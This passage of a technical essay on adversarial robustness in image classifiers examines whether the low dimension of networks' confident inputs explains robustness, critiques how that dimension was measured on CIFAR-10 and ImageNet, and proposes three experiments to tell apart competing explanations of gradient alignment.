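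The comparison with summed logits also depends on the component that the logit gradients share, because without it they sum to zero. Walker and colleagues derive another case in which this component disappears. For cross-entropy with C classes, their optimal classifier gives the correct logit a gradient of γ√(C − 1)x and each of the others −γx/√(C − 1), where γ is positive, so the gradients sum to zero. Measuring the shared component directly would therefore be more informative than comparing more pictures.

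### The dimension of confident inputs

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes a different geometric explanation of adversarial vulnerability. If the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class fills most of pixel space, every image is close to that set, and a small change is enough to make the network confidently misclassify the image.

The paper illustrates the idea with a random d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. On CIFAR-10, as robust accuracy rose, the measured dimension of the set of confident inputs fell, and the squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. The relation between dimension and robust accuracy also appeared on ImageNet, where confident inputs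 for a standard ResNet-50 spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

"Dimension" here describes the spread of a sample. Class probabilities change continuously with the input, so every confident input has a small ball of other confident inputs around it. The full set of confident inputs is therefore 3,072-dimensional for any CIFAR-10 network that has such inputs.

The sampling method also affects the result, because each search starts from uniform random noise. A standard network becomes confident after only a short path, so the samples remain almost as varied as that noise. The published spectra fit this explanation, since uniform noise has a variance of 0.083 in every direction and the variances of the standard networks' samples cluster around 0.1. With CLIP, which matches images to text, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as real descriptions.

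A low participation ratio also does not show that the noise has gone. If the search leaves the noise unchanged in all 3,072 directions but adds a variance of 6 in ten of them, the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 255, close to the value for the most robust networks. The paper's second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, provides some evidence that robust networks remove noise. It fell from at least 500 for a standard network to about 150 for the most robust ones, although both figures are lower bounds.

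Differences in confidence also confound the comparison. Because robust networks are less confident, the 90% threshold excludes many ordinary photographs of the class. Dividing every logit by the same constant greater than 1 lowers confidence without changing any prediction or the robust accuracy, but it changes which inputs pass the threshold. A fairer comparison would first rescale the logits to give all networks the same average confidence on test images. It could also start from photographs of other classes instead of noise.

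None of the three accounts predicts the finding on its own:

- The off-manifold account concerns sensitivity near real images. Insensitivity to a normal direction lets a network stay confident further along that direction, which makes the confident set wider there.
- Under the score account, an unnatural image should have a low density. But p(y|x) depends only on the relative densities of the classes, so it can be high even when all of them are tiny.
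- The margin account predicts a greater distance to confident inputs of another class, if the boundary also moves away from noise images. For the truck class, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* found that distances from photographs and from noise were strongly correlated across networks. Longer paths could then reduce the measured dimension.

The margin account comes closest, but only slightly, because robust accuracy already measures whether small changes can move an image across the decision boundary.

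The best possible classifier need not have a low-dimensional confident set. In the earlier example of two classes along an axis, the log-odds are 1.98x₁, so the best classifier is more than 90% confident in the positive class wherever x₁ exceeds 1.11, whatever the second coordinate is. The confident set is a half-plane, although the data lie on or near a line.

### Three proposed experiments

No published study appears to have run the experiments proposed below. Each would measure a quantity for which the explanations make different predictions.

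#### Proposal 1: a distractor that varies

The first experiment combines a generated digit with a generated letter "A" whose style varies independently of the label. Two decoders, each taking a code of ten numbers, produce the 32 × 32 blocks, and the digit appears above or below the letter at random. The tangent space at each image has ten signal directions from the digit and ten distractor directions from the letter, in 2,048 dimensions. The chance level of alignment with either group is √(10/2048), or about 0.07.

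After standard training and again after adversarial training, one would measure what fraction of the gradient's length lies in the digit's directions and what fraction lies in the letter's, for both the logit and log p(y|x). The signal version of the off-manifold account predicts a large fraction in the digit's directions and almost none in the letter's. The broader version requires only that the gradient be tangent to the data manifold, so it allows components in both. The score account predicts a clear letter component in the logit gradient but none in the gradient of log p(y|x). If the gradient were parallel to the image, the digit and letter blocks would both be visible in proportion to their brightness.

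#### Proposal 2: the pull back from noise

The second experiment needs only published CIFAR-10 networks. It adds Gaussian noise u with standard deviation 0.1 to a test image and computes the cosine between the logit gradient at the noisy image and −u, the direction that removes the noise. The noise is about 5.5 long, well beyond the usual ℓ₂ training radii. The length matters because Zhu and colleagues' version of the score account predicts a flat region close to the data.

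A class score should point largely along −u, with an expected cosine of about 0.9 if the fine detail of CIFAR-10 is treated as Gaussian. Under the off-manifold account, the cosine should be near 0, because the noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold and the gradient should be tangent to it. A gradient parallel to the noisy image would have a cosine of about −0.18. The cosine for a random direction has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so a few hundred images would be enough to distinguish these outcomes.

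Repeating the measurement with log p(y|x) provides a negative control. If the classes share a manifold, the pull back towards it cancels, and the cosine should be near 0 even under the score account. A network trained to model the density of images, like that of Grathwohl and colleagues, would provide a positive control, since the gradients of its logits should include this pull if it has learned the density well.

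#### Proposal 3: inverted digits

The third experiment isolates the margin account by training the same robust network on MNIST and on a copy with black and white swapped. The swap replaces each image x with 1 − x, which leaves the tangent space unchanged and reverses the sign of the score. Under the off-manifold and score accounts, the gradient maps should therefore be the same in both cases, apart from sign.

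The image vector changes much more. The black background of an ordinary MNIST image contributes nothing to the vector, whereas the white background of the inverted copy contributes most of its length. If robust training turns the gradient towards the image, the background should appear in the second network's gradients. The networks must receive raw pixel values, because subtracting the average image first would make the two inputs exact negatives of each other.
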